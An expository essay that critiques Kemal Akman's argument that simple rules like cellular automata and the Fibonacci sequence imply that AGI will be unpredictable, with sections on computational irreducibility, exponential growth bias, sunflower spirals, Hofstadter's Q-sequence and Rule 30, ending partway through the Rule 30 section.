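# Simple Rules, Complex Behaviour and the Limits of Human Prediction

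## The argument from simple rules to unpredictable technology

Some very short instructions, applied repeatedly, produce behaviour that people do not foresee. The standard examples from mathematics and computing are cellular automata and recursive sequences. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each by the same rule, according to its own state and its neighbours' states. In a recursive sequence, each number is calculated from earlier ones. The best known is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Some writers infer from such examples that complicated technology, especially advanced AI, must be even harder to predict.

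Kemal Akman made a short version of this inference in *Security and Complexity Issues Implicated in Strong Artificial Intelligence, an Introduction*, a February 2011 post on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. His profile there lists work in cryptography, network protocols and vulnerability research. Akman (2011) wanted to give general readers a feeling for the problems of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant self-improving systems with the flexibility of a living being and the accuracy of a machine. He pointed out that many cellular automaton rules fit into 32 bits, the space of four letters, and still generate "astounding complexity", and he gave the Fibonacci sequence as another example of unexpected complexity. He argued that ordinary software is far more complex than any basic formula "and thus many orders of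 magnitude less predictable", and that AGI would stand several orders of magnitude above software.

Laid out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Cellular automata and the Fibonacci sequence follow very short rules, yet people find the results hard to understand or predict by common sense.
2. Ordinary software follows rules that are many orders of magnitude more complex.
3. The more complex the rules, the less predictable the behaviour.
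4. So ordinary software is many orders of magnitude less predictable than an automaton or a number sequence.
5. AGI would follow rules more complex again, comparable in complexity to natural human language.
6. So AGI would be less predictable than software.

Akman did not write out the general claim that predictability falls as rules grow more complex. It sits behind his word "thus".

Two steps in this argument are doubtful. The first is the inference that a system is unpredictable because it surprises people. Akman's evidence about automata is that common sense copes badly with them, which he attributes to the human mind. Evolution fitted people to deal with predators, social life and children, and left them with biases that serve them poorly among machines. This is evidence about forecasters, but he draws a conclusion about software and AGI. A person can fail to guess a number that a formula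 gives at once, and may guess well after a week of practice, although the system has not changed. For *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a study of how predictable AI systems seem to people, researchers asked 20 online workers what feeling able to predict such a system meant to them. One replied that the system would become more predictable "to me" with experience. The resulting theory separates epistemic predictability, which depends on what the observer knows, from aleatory predictability, which depends on how much chance there is in the system.

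Akman's other doubtful step is to infer that a longer rule makes behaviour less predictable. The length of a rule and the difficulty of a forecast are different quantities, and he cites no measurement that relates them. Calling something "orders of magnitude" less predictable also requires a scale of predictability, and he does not name one. An earlier remark in his post is evidence against the inference. The internet worms and denial-of-service attacks of the preceding years ran on ordinary, complex software, but he wrote that they all followed a narrow and predictable pattern because the computers, the network protocols and human weaknesses constrained them.

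### Rules, shortcuts and irreducibility

A rule here is a fixed instruction that produces the next state of a system from its present or earlier states. Iteration means applying the rule again to its own result, so the rule "double the number" turns 1 into 2, then 4, then 8. This rule is deterministic because each number has exactly one successor, unlike "toss a coin, and double the number if it lands heads". Fibonacci's rule and those of the standard cellular automata are also deterministic, so chance plays no part in their surprising results.

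One simple automaton starts as an endless row of white cells with one black cell in it. At each step, a cell becomes black if it or either of its neighbours was black at the previous step. There are three black cells after one step, five after two, and $2n+1$ after $n$, so we can calculate that step 1,000 has 2,001 black cells without drawing the 999 rows in between. The formula is a shortcut, meaning a way to learn a later state with much less work than computing every state before it. Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002), a book on the behaviour of simple programs, gives the orbit of an idealised planet as the classic case, since astronomers can calculate the planet's position on a distant date without calculating it for each day before then.

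Some shortcuts save more computation than others. The philosopher of science Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) illustrates this in *Setting the Demons Loose* with a bacterium that divides in two every generation, as do all its descendants. One program adds one new bacterium for each bacterium already present, which takes $2^n - 1$ additions over $n$ generations. A faster program doubles the total $n$ times. A third skips the intermediate generations and computes $2^n$ directly, and its number of operations grows only as the logarithm of $n$. For 30 generations, the first program needs 1,073,741,823 additions, the second needs 30 doublings, and the third needs seven multiplications if it uses repeated squaring.

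Some systems seem to offer no shortcut for predicting their behaviour. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can learn what it will do without going through almost as many steps as the system itself. He prints three automata with cells of three colours side by side. Two of them fall into simple repetition, and a reader can work out their later states at a glance. For the third, Wolfram sees no method but to trace every step. He is right to say only that it "appears" irreducible, because a picture without an obvious pattern does not prove that no shortcut exists. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that Wolfram never defines "as many steps", and the formal versions that others have since proposed differ in what they rule out.

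Irreducibility differs from chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Forecasts of a chaotic system fail because the starting state cannot be measured exactly enough. With an irreducible system, Wolfram stresses, a forecaster may know the rule and the starting state perfectly and still have to work through every step. Wolfram grants that one can always find the outcome by running the system, but there is no way to get it sooner.

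Writers have extended the idea well beyond automata. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* applies it to AI systems whose workings nobody can read directly. Uricchio and Scagliola (2026), a professor of tax law and a professor of electroacoustic music, use it in *Governing the Rule Space* to think about the regulation of quantum technologies. They adopt it conditionally and do not claim that anyone has demonstrated it for legal systems. That caution is sensible, since evidence from automata does not show that the idea holds for law.

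A system is universal if, with a suitable starting state, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. A laptop, for example, executes only a few tens of kinds of simple instruction, but it can play chess or keep accounts depending on the program it is running. In Wolfram's comparison, a cellular automaton's rule corresponds roughly to the hardware's instructions and its starting pattern to the program. Some automata with very short rules are universal.

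A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program can answer all of them correctly. For some automata, no program can correctly determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, a result that rests on Alan Turing's work of the 1930s. Running the automaton may settle the question quickly, and in one of Wolfram's examples 36 steps are enough. But if a pattern is still growing after a million steps, an observer cannot tell from the run so far whether it will die out at step two million. Many particular patterns are still easy to decide. Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that the theorem rules out a single method that works for everything but still allows many methods that each work for a broad range of cases.

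### Four questions about a prediction

"Will this system be predictable?" has no answer until someone says what would count as predicting it. A prediction has a target, a precision, a horizon and a set of permitted tools, which gives four questions to put to any claim that something is unpredictable:

- What is the forecaster trying to predict?
- How close must the forecast come?
- How far ahead must it reach?
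- What may the forecaster use: common sense, a formula, past data, a computer, a full simulation?

A system can be predictable in aggregate even when its details are not. Nobody can follow the molecules of air in a room, but the ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, gives a simple relation between the pressure, volume and temperature of the gas. The physicist Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, uses this example against Wolfram and concludes that irreducibility reflects a failure to find the relevant variables. The example does not fully support that conclusion, because the gas law does not predict where any one molecule will be.

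With AI systems, the choice of what to predict also matters because users often want outputs they could not have foreseen. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company would like the wording to be original, even surprising, but it needs to predict whether the speech will offend anybody and whether it will sell the product. Foreseeing which outcome will occur also differs from being able to list the possible outcomes, which Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, call prestating them. They hold that present AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable, a term they reserve for such things as the evolution of the biosphere.

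The precision required matters as much. "About a billion" is an excellent forecast of the number of bacteria after 30 generations, but it is wrong if the task requires the exact count. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a work on the step from general to superintelligent AI, makes a similar point about chess. Perfect play requires an exhaustive search through a tree of moves too large for any computer, while very strong play takes far less computation. A good approximation may therefore be possible even when finding the perfect answer has been proved impossible. The same work adds that, for many problems, the only way to learn how good an easily computed approximation is may be to find it and run it.

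The horizon is the easiest of the four to overlook. Anyone with a pencil can work out the next row of a simple automaton, but the ten-millionth row is much harder. Undecidable questions of the kind described above have no horizon, because they ask whether something will ever happen. Limiting the number of steps makes such a question decidable, because a computer can run the automaton for that many steps and check the result, however much computation that takes.

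As for tools, Wolfram writes of one automaton that a person who looked only at its rule would have "no realistic way to foresee" its behaviour, and in the next sentence that computer experiments easily reveal it. Both statements are true of the same system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this dependence into a definition. In simplified notation, the unpredictability of a system is

$$Q = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, S(\hat p, v) \,\right]$$

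Here $v$ is the outcome that the forecaster cares about, measured at a stated horizon, and $\hat p$ is a probabilistic forecast of it. $S$ is a penalty that grows as the forecast departs from what happens. $F_b$ is the family of forecasting methods available within a budget $b$ of data, time and computing power. Unpredictability is the average penalty for the best method in $F_b$, and a larger budget can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

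Six imaginary self-driving cars illustrate the definition. Each succeeds on 62.5% of its journeys on average. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a simple curve fitted to that variable predicts them well. Predicting the failures of cars C and D requires a method that also takes account of fog. Simple methods predict the failures of cars E and F badly, even when they use both variables. A buyer who knew only the average would think the six cars equally good. With the curve for car A, the buyer would also know when not to drive it, but no simple method would help as much with car F.

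The definition also separates chance from difficulty. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 70%, which has an average squared error of 0.21 however much computing power the forecaster has. For a deterministic system with a known rule and starting state, a forecaster with unlimited computing power can reduce the error to zero at any finite horizon by running the rule. A cellular automaton is therefore unpredictable only when the forecaster's tools are limited or the question has no finite horizon.

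Akman's evidence about automata concerns only prediction by common sense. In his conclusion about software, he does not specify a method of prediction, or whether the thing to be predicted is a program's exact output, its failures, or its effects on the world. His argument is much stronger under some interpretations than others.

### Why intuition fails, according to Wolfram

Akman traces the failure of common sense to evolution, while Wolfram offers a more specific cause. Everyday experience leads people to expect that a complicated object had complicated plans, and Wolfram thinks this expectation comes mostly from engineering. An engineer starts from the behaviour she wants and looks for a system that will produce it. To do so reliably, she has to keep to systems whose behaviour she can foresee. So the systems for which people know both the rules and the results are generally the predictable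 ones. Nature has no such restriction, and in Wolfram's view simple rules with complex results are common there.

Wolfram thinks that the same habit misled researchers. They had considered two-dimensional automata as early as the 1950s, but mostly they constructed complicated rules to get fairly simple behaviour. Wolfram reports that they did not try simple rules because they assumed substantial complexity would need even more complicated ones. This is his own account, and in it he is the discoverer. His older examples do not depend on it, though. A short rule generates the prime numbers, whose distribution looks random in many respects, and by the 1700s mathematicians had computed more than a hundred digits of π without finding any order in them.

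If Wolfram is right about where the intuition comes from, his explanation is a reason not to apply the lesson of the automata directly to technology. The automata surprise people because nobody selected them for foreseeable behaviour, but engineers do select for it, including when they build software. Wolfram himself distinguishes practical computing from his automata, observing that a programmer typically has to write a complicated program to make a computer do something correspondingly complicated. The length of such a program shows how much its programmers had to specify, and it may be long because they wanted to control each part of what it does.

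Wolfram's wider theory is hard to reconcile with the idea that predictability keeps falling as rules grow. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple all perform computations of equivalent sophistication. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he applies it to forecasters too, and concludes that neither people nor AI systems can systematically "jump ahead" of such a system. On this view, a short rule can already produce computations of the greatest possible sophistication, so a longer rule cannot surpass it, although each of its steps may take more computation. The principle is a conjecture, and Tabatabaei Ghomi considers it open to objection, so it cannot refute Akman. But a writer who uses automata as the model of unpredictability cannot assume that software must be less predictable.

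Engineers can restrict themselves to systems they understand only while they choose the rules, and Akman expected AGI to rewrite its own rules. He thought people would have direct control over the first version and its starting conditions, but little after that. He therefore advised building the first version the way engineers build rockets, as precisely as possible and with a spare for every part, though he noted that many launches still fail.

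## The Fibonacci sequence

Akman's other example has a rule that a child can follow, and mathematicians have several ways to predict its results. The Fibonacci sequence starts from $F(0) = 0$ and $F(1) = 1$, and in symbols its rule is:

$$F(n) = F(n-1) + F(n-2)$$

The terms from $F(1)$ to $F(12)$ are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89 and 144. They soon become large. $F(30)$ is 832,040, $F(50)$ is 12,586,269,025, and $F(100)$ is 354,224,848,179,261,915,075.

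Each term is about 1.6 times the one before. The ratio is 1.625 for 13 and 8, 1.615 for 21 and 13, and 1.619 for 34 and 21, and it settles towards the golden ratio, $\varphi = (1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$. To see why, suppose that a sequence grows by the same factor $x$ at every step. It can obey Fibonacci's rule only if $x^2 = x + 1$. This equation has two solutions, $\varphi$ and $\psi = (1-\sqrt5)/2 \approx -0.618$. Any sequence that obeys the rule is a mixture of powers of these two numbers, and the starting values 0 and 1 fix the mixture:

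$$F(n) = \frac{\varphi^n - \psi^n}{\sqrt5}$$

This is Binet's formula, named after the French mathematician Jacques Binet. The powers of $\psi$ shrink towards zero, and the part of the formula that contains them is always smaller than one half, so $F(n)$ is the whole number nearest to $\varphi^n/\sqrt5$. For $n = 10$, $\varphi^n/\sqrt5$ is about 55.004, and the tenth term is 55.

Binet's formula gives the size of a distant term at once, but anyone who wants every digit of $F(100)$ must first know $\varphi$ to more than 20 digits. The fast-doubling method avoids this by working only with whole numbers. Two identities lead from the terms near position $k$ to the terms near position $2k$:

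$$F(2k) = F(k)\,[\,2F(k+1) - F(k)\,]$$
$$F(2k+1) = F(k)^2 + F(k+1)^2$$

To reach $F(30)$, the method goes from position 1 to positions 3, 7, 15 and 30, keeping two neighbouring terms at each position before the last. At position 15 these terms are 610 and 987, so the first identity gives $F(30) = 610 \times (2 \times 987 - 610) = 832{,}040$. Calculating $F(30)$ takes four doublings, and $F(100)$ takes six.

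A computer program that merely copies the definition repeats most of its work. To find $F(30)$, it calls itself to find $F(29)$ and $F(28)$. To find $F(29)$, it works out $F(28)$ a second time, and the repetition multiplies at every level below. The program makes 2,692,537 calls before it has $F(30)$. For $F(100)$, a computer that made a billion calls a second would need about 36,000 years. A person with a pencil can reach $F(30)$ in 29 additions, so the waste comes from the program, though someone who watched only the program might decide that the sequence itself was very hard to predict.

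Even a good shortcut leaves some work. The millionth Fibonacci number has 208,988 digits, so the computer has to handle very large numbers in the last of its 19 doublings, and just printing the result takes a while. Finding only the last digit doesn't require a computer. The last digits of the Fibonacci numbers repeat every 60 terms, so the millionth term ends in 5, like the 40th, which is 102,334,155.

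### Why people underestimate the growth

Someone who sees 34 followed by 55 and expects every later step to add 21 will guess 475 for $F(30)$. The right answer is more than 1,700 times as large. The Fibonacci numbers grow exponentially, by about 62% per step, and people tend to underestimate such growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of research on this bias, follows the economists Stango and Zinman in defining it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively."

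In the classic 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a series that multiplied by about 2.7 every year and asked for its value in 1979, the tenth year. If the series continued at the same rate, the answer was $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Nine out of ten participants gave less than half of that.

According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people applied a constant growth factor at each step, but one that was much too small. Where the true factor was $e^b$, they behaved as if it were $\alpha e^{\beta b}$, with $\alpha$ equal to 1 or a little more and $\beta$ typically below 0.2. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, a person faced with a quantity that multiplies by 2.72 every year would multiply it by 1.22 instead. They would expect it to grow to 2.7 times its size in five years, when it will grow to 148 times.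 This error differs slightly from the one Stango and Zinman define, because the imagined curve still bends upwards, but over a few steps it bends so little that it is hard to tell from a straight line.

As the title of that work indicates, showing people more of the series did not improve their forecasts. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar instead used decreasing series, such as the land available per person rather than the number of people per square kilometre. This made the error considerably smaller, both for numbers and for graphs. About a quarter of the people who worked with numbers now gave answers that met the statistical norm. Both versions describe the same growth process, so at least part of the difficulty lies in how people see it.

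A well-known puzzle illustrates the same difficulty without any figures to extrapolate. In the version in *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment for mathematics*, algae on a pond double in area every day and cover it completely after 60 days. They cover half of the pond on day 59 but less than a thousandth on day 50, when a visitor might reasonably see no cause for worry. In 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers ran further experiments with a pond of duckweed and again found that people underestimated the growth.

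People are much better at continuing a straight line than an exponential curve. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They varied the type of trend, the scale of the vertical axis, the amount of noise in the data, and whether participants pointed to the answer or named a number. Participants extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, so their trouble with exponential growth does not come from a general inability to read trends.

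Hanjo Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, presents the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more often as they tried to explain the COVID-19 pandemic. One weakness is that the scoring would count participants as biased if they expected the growth to level off, although real growth often does and a few numbers do not determine the tenth. *Intuition and exponential growth* accepts that the bias is real but also grants that exponential models may describe populations, epidemics and new technologies only for a time. This objection does not apply to the Fibonacci sequence, because the rule fixes every term, but it matters a good deal for forecasts of technology, where nobody knows how long the growth will last.

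Compound interest also has a right answer, and people still miss it. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) describes an experiment in which most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years, and so grossly underestimated what they would have at retirement. If someone deposits 1,000 dollars at the end of each year at 5% interest, the balance after ten years is about 12,600 dollars. Growth in a straight line would bring it to about 50,000 after 40 years, but the actual balance would be about 120,800. Borrowers likewise underestimate how fast a debt will grow, and later have to spend less than they had planned. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* lists several studies that connect this bias with decisions about debt, saving and household consumption, including one by Stango and Zinman and a later one by Levy and Tasoff.

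Instruction seems to help, though not equally for everyone. In late March 2020, Lammers and colleagues found that Americans perceived the spread of COVID-19 as roughly linear. Telling people how to avoid this error raised their estimates of the spread and their support for social distancing. Researchers have also found the error in people with an advanced mathematical education, though such education may make it easier to correct. Before researchers taught people about exponential growth, those with more mathematical education did no better than the others, but they learned more from the lesson.

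People are also poor judges of when they need help. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered participants help with the arithmetic and measured how much they would pay for it. The amount was almost unrelated to how much the help would improve their answers. This suggests that confidence is an unreliable guide to when to use a calculator.

In an old legend, the inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The ruler thinks this modest, but the 64 squares require $2^{64} - 1$ grains, more than 18 quintillion. Hardly any rule is simpler than doubling, and the formula for the total is short. The Fibonacci sequence surprises people in much the same way, mainly because its terms become larger than they expect, yet Binet's formula gives the size of any term directly.

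### Sunflowers, shells and stock markets

To support his description, Akman wrote in his Lifeboat Foundation post that the sequence can be drawn as a spiral like that of a snail's shell, that a combination of such spirals can resemble the head of a sunflower, and that a thorough understanding of the sequence is enough to model some fundamental dynamics of the stock market and the global economy. The last claim fits badly with the rest of his argument, because if a one-line formula did capture the dynamics of the economy, the economy would be a complicated system that people could predict.

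The seeds in a sunflower head form two sets of spirals, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. The number of spirals in each set is usually a Fibonacci number, such as 34 one way and 55 the other. The pattern comes from where each new seed forms relative to the older ones, without any counting by the plant.

The physicists Stéphane Douady and Yves Couder reproduced this process without a plant in the early 1990s. They let drops of a magnetic fluid fall at regular intervals into the middle of a dish of oil. A magnetic field made the drops repel one another and drift towards the edge, so each new drop moved towards the largest gap left by the earlier ones. When the drops fell slowly, only the previous drop affected each new one, which moved off in the opposite direction. When they fell faster, several earlier drops affected each new one, and the angle between successive drops settled near 137.5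 degrees. This is the golden angle, which divides a full circle in the golden ratio.

The golden angle leads to Fibonacci numbers of spirals because certain multiples of it come close to whole turns. Thirty-four golden angles fall within five degrees of 13 full turns, and 55 of them within three degrees of 21 full turns. Two seeds 34 places apart in order of age therefore lie in nearly the same direction from the centre. People see a chain of such seeds as a spiral, and there are 34 of these spirals.

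In the 1950s, Alan Turing saw how growth could carry a plant from one Fibonacci number to the next. *Novel Fibonacci and non-Fibonacci structure in the sunflower* (Swinton and Ochu, 2016) explains that he realised the numbers of spirals can change in only a few ways while the pattern deforms smoothly. A head with 21 and 34 spirals, for example, can change to one with 34 and 55, where 55 is the sum of 21 and 34. Turing could not prove this, but Douady and Couder later proved it for a range of models. A head that begins with other small numbers will follow the same addition rule along another sequence, such as the Lucas sequence (1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29, 47, 76).

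Swinton and Ochu tested the pattern on a large scale. For the centenary of Turing's birth in 2012, a museum in Manchester invited the public to grow sunflowers, count the spirals and send in photographs. The project collected data on 657 sunflowers. One of the two researchers then counted the spirals in the photographs again, without looking at the public's figures, which gave 768 counts:

| Number of spirals | Counts | Share |
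|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci number | 565 | 74% |
| Lucas number | 41 | 5% |
| Twice a Fibonacci number | 25 | 3% |
| Another sequence with the same rule (1, 4, 5, 9, 14 ...) | 1 | under 1% |
| One less than a Fibonacci number | 49 | 6% |
| One more than a Fibonacci number | 17 | 2% |
| Anything else | 70 | 9% |

Nearly one count in five thus had no Fibonacci structure. Two earlier surveys, covering 459 heads together, had reported no such cases, but neither explained how its author assigned the numbers. Counting spirals involves judgement, and the public and the reviewer disagreed about 266 of the 745 families of spirals they both counted. Where the reviewer found a count unambiguous, it was a Fibonacci number 85% of the time, so some of the exceptions probably reflect poor photographs or decaying flowers. Other exceptions are clear. One small head had 19 spirals one way and 18 the other, and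 a larger one had 50 and 48, which no model of this kind would produce. Counts one below a Fibonacci number were also far more common than counts one above, and chance does not explain the difference. Swinton and Ochu think a full account will have to include random disturbances during growth.

Smaller numbers are weaker evidence. Swinton and Ochu repeat the botanist Cooke's warning that all but three of the first 17 whole numbers are Fibonacci numbers or their close relatives, so a flower with eight petals shows very little. Other parts of a flower can also depart from the pattern. In *Variations in ray flower numbers of Common Daisy (Bellis perennis L.)*, Neumann (2026) counted the white outer florets of 563 daisies from 34 populations in north-eastern Germany. The most common number was 42 and the median was 46, neither of which is a Fibonacci number. The Fibonacci rule is a good guide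 to the spirals of a typical large sunflower, but it is not reliable for every flower.

The claim about shells is weaker. A snail or nautilus adds material at the open end of its shell and keeps roughly the same shape as it grows. This produces a logarithmic spiral, which widens by a constant factor with every turn, but that factor can take any value. The spiral that people draw from Fibonacci numbers, with quarter circles inside a growing set of squares, widens by a factor of about 1.618, the golden ratio, every quarter turn, or nearly seven every full turn. The nautilus does not follow this ratio. The mathematician Clement Falbo measured nautilus shells in a San Francisco museum and found an average factor of about 1.33 per quarter turn, or roughly three per full turn.

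Some traders do use Fibonacci numbers to forecast prices. They divide a term of the sequence by the term one, two or three places later, which gives ratios of about 61.8%, 38.2% and 23.6%. If a share rises from $100 to $200 and then starts to fall, they expect the fall to pause or reverse once it has undone one of these percentages of the rise, for instance at $161.80 or $138.20. Roy Batchelor and Richard Ramyar tested the idea on the Dow Jones index of American shares in *Magic Numbers in the Dow* (2006). They found that Fibonacci ratios between successive price movements were no more common than chance would produce. Akman cited no evidence for his stronger claim about the whole economy, which the sequence is unlikely to model because it has no inputs for interest rates, harvests or wars.

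### Hofstadter's Q-sequence

A small change to Fibonacci's rule produces a sequence that is much harder to predict. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced it in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979):

$$Q(n) = Q(n - Q(n-1)) + Q(n - Q(n-2)), \qquad Q(1) = Q(2) = 1$$

Each term is still the sum of two earlier terms, but the last two terms now give the distances to count back from the new term to find the numbers to add. For $Q(3)$, the last two terms are both 1. Counting back one place leads to $Q(2)$ both times, so $Q(3) = 1 + 1 = 2$. For $Q(4)$, the last two terms are 2 and 1, which lead to $Q(2)$ and $Q(3)$, so $Q(4) = 1 + 2 = 3$. The first ten terms are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6. OEIS's *Hofstadter Q-sequence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, explains that the 18th term is $Q(8) + Q(9) = 5 + 6 = 11$ because the two terms before it are 10 and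 9.

The sequence first falls at the 16th term, from 10 to 9, and its jumps grow larger. Terms 47 to 49, for example, are 24, 32 and 24. Hofstadter described the result as "chaos produced in a very orderly manner", using "chaos" loosely to mean disorder. He wondered whether a formula might give the terms without recursion. Nobody has found such a formula or proved that none exists.

A rough forecast is easy because the terms stay close to $n/2$. Rosetta Code's *Hofstadter Q sequence* gives the thousandth term as 502. If every earlier term is about half its position, the rule adds two terms from about $n/2$ places before position $n$. Each is about $n/4$, so their sum is about $n/2$. This argues only that $n/2$ is consistent with the rule, and OEIS lists the sequence's true rate of growth as unknown.

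The physicist Klaus Pinn found more order by computing tens of millions of terms. His paper *Order and Chaos in Hofstadter's Q(n) Sequence* reports that the terms fall into generations, each about twice as long as the one before, and that most terms are sums of two terms from the previous generation. A burst of larger jumps marks the start of each generation. The early bursts come at positions 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and so on, doubling eight times in a row to reach 768. Another doubling would put the next burst at 1,536, but it comes at 1,522, and after that the starting points are less well defined.

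No one knows whether the sequence goes on for ever. If a term is larger than its own position, the rule for the next term counts back past the beginning of the list, where there are no terms. Mathematicians then say that the sequence dies. To prove that it never dies, they must show that $Q(n)$ is at most $n$ for every $n$. Deane and Gentile (2023), in *A diluted version of the problem of the existence of the Hofstadter sequence*, report that computers have checked the first 30 billion terms without finding a failure. MathWorld's *Hofstadter's Q-Sequence*, which cites work from 2026, still describes the question as open.

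The obvious proof, by induction, fails. The next term, at position $n$, is the sum of two earlier terms. If every earlier term is no larger than its position, each of the two could still be almost as large as $n$, so this shows only that their sum is below $2n$. A better bound would require knowing where the two terms lie in the sequence, but their positions depend on the last two values, which nobody can predict.

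Pinn's measurements suggest that the sequence is very unlikely to end early, if later terms behave like the measured ones. The typical distance of a term from $n/2$ grows roughly as $n^{0.88}$, more slowly than $n$ itself, so the deviations become proportionally smaller. In the 24th generation the terms average about 18 million, with a standard deviation of about 216,000. A term would have to lie some 80 standard deviations above the average to end the sequence. However, this is a statistical argument about a deterministic sequence, and one exceptional term would be enough to refute it.

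The same rule does fail from some other starting points. Fox (2018), in *A New Approach to the Hofstadter Q-Recurrence*, studied what happens when the list begins 1, 2, 3, up to some number $N$. With $N = 8$ the sequence ends after 420 terms, because the 420th is 430 and the next term would require looking back past the start of the list. Fox proved that for every $N$ from 21 upwards the sequence has exactly $N + 28$ terms. With $N = 2$ or $N = 3$ it is Hofstadter's sequence without the first 1, and nobody knows whether it ends. The same is true of seven other sequences in the family, which all last for at least 30 million terms.

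Other starting values make the sequence easy to predict. If it begins 3, 2, 1, it continues 3, 5, 4, 3, 8, 7, 3, 11, 10, and a simple formula gives every term. Positions 4, 7, 10 and so on hold a 3, while positions 5, 8, 11 and so on hold their own position numbers. With another start, and the convention that all terms before the first are zero, every third term is a Fibonacci number and the rest are constant. The rule is equally short in all these cases, but the first few terms determine whether a formula exists and whether the sequence can continue indefinitely.

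Changes to the rule can have equally large effects, and a longer rule can be easier to predict. The mathematician Stephen Tanny inserted two small subtractions into Hofstadter's rule:

$$T(n) = T(n-1-T(n-1)) + T(n-2-T(n-2))$$

With the starting values 1, 1, 1, this sequence never decreases and reaches every positive whole number, and Pinn calls its behaviour completely predictable. Hofstadter's own G-sequence, $G(n) = n - G(G(n-1))$ with $G(0) = 0$, also applies the sequence to itself, but $G(n)$ can be found directly by dividing $n+1$ by the golden ratio, $\varphi$, and rounding down. A pocket calculator can therefore find the millionth term, 618,034.

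Deane and Gentile have proved survival for a simpler relative of the Q-sequence. They kept one of the two awkward terms and replaced the other with a list $f$ that the mathematician chooses:

$$q(n) = q(n - q(n-1)) + f(n), \qquad q(1) = 1$$

If $f$ starts at zero and at each step either stays the same or rises by 1, the sequence $q$ never dies. The proof works because a larger $f(n)$ also makes the rule count back further, to smaller terms. If $f(n) = i$, the rule counts back at least $i$ places to a term no larger than $n - i$, so adding $i$ gives a total of at most $n$. Hofstadter's original sequence does not meet the condition because the second number in its sum sometimes falls, as it does from 5 at position 13 to 4 at position 14.

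Deane and Gentile's later paper, *Some Subsets of Set F in the Diluted Hofstadter Problem* (2025), shows how hard it is to extend this result. It gives the highest and lowest values that each entry of $f$ can take if $q$ is to survive, but staying within these limits does not guarantee survival. Thirty lists of length four fall within them, but only 24 keep $q$ alive for four terms, and for longer lists the surviving share becomes tiny. If the entries of $f$ are negative from some point on, $q$ must die, and Deane and Gentile calculated the latest position at which this can happen. In general, they have no simple way to tell whether a list will work other than computing $q$ from it.

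For at least one rule of this type, no general method can determine from the starting values whether the sequence will fail. In *An Undecidable Nested Recurrence Relation*, Celaya and Ruskey (2012) built a longer rule similar to Hofstadter's and showed that it can imitate a tag system, a simple model of computation that works on strings of letters. At each step, a tag system deletes the first two letters of the string and adds new ones at the end, chosen according to the first letter deleted. In one of their examples, the letter a adds abb, b adds c, and c adds a. Starting from abab, the string is reduced to a single letter after 11 steps and the process stops. Starting from abcb, it soon enters a loop and never stops. Tag systems of this kind can carry out any computation, and no general method can determine whether a given one will stop. Celaya and Ruskey encoded a tag system in the starting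 values of their sequence so that the sequence fails exactly when the tag system stops.

Whether a sequence under their rule continues forever is therefore undecidable too. The theorem covers all possible starting values of a different rule, so it does not settle Hofstadter's question about the single sequence that begins 1, 1. There may still be a proof that this sequence continues forever, and if it stops, a long enough computation will find the term at which it does.

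## Rule 30, a cellular automaton with no known shortcut

Akman's main evidence came from cellular automata. The simplest family is the elementary cellular automata. Each is an endless row of black and white cells, in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours. A rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

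Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255. To find a rule's number, write 1 for black and 0 for white, list the combinations from 111 down to 000, and read the eight new colours as a binary number. For Rule 30 the list is:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read as a binary number, 00011110 is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2, or 30. The list for the automaton with $2n+1$ black cells after $n$ steps is 11111110, which makes it Rule 254.

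An elementary rule therefore needs eight bits, the space of one letter. Akman's figure of 32 bits fits a larger family of more than four billion rules, in which each cell also responds to the cells two places away. A rule in that family takes 32 bits because five cells have 32 combinations of colours. The correction supports Akman's point that tiny rules can have complicated results, since a quarter of the space he allowed is enough. The elementary automata are also a good test of his belief that longer rules are less predictable. All 256 rules have the same length, yet some are trivial to predict, while mathematicians have found no shortcut for predicting Rule 30 in about 40 years.

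### Working Rule 30 by hand

The table for Rule 30 reduces to a short formula:

$$\text{new cell} = \text{left XOR (centre OR right)}$$

OR gives black if at least one of two cells is black, and XOR gives black if exactly one is. The new cell copies the left neighbour if the centre and right cells are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite colour to the left neighbour.

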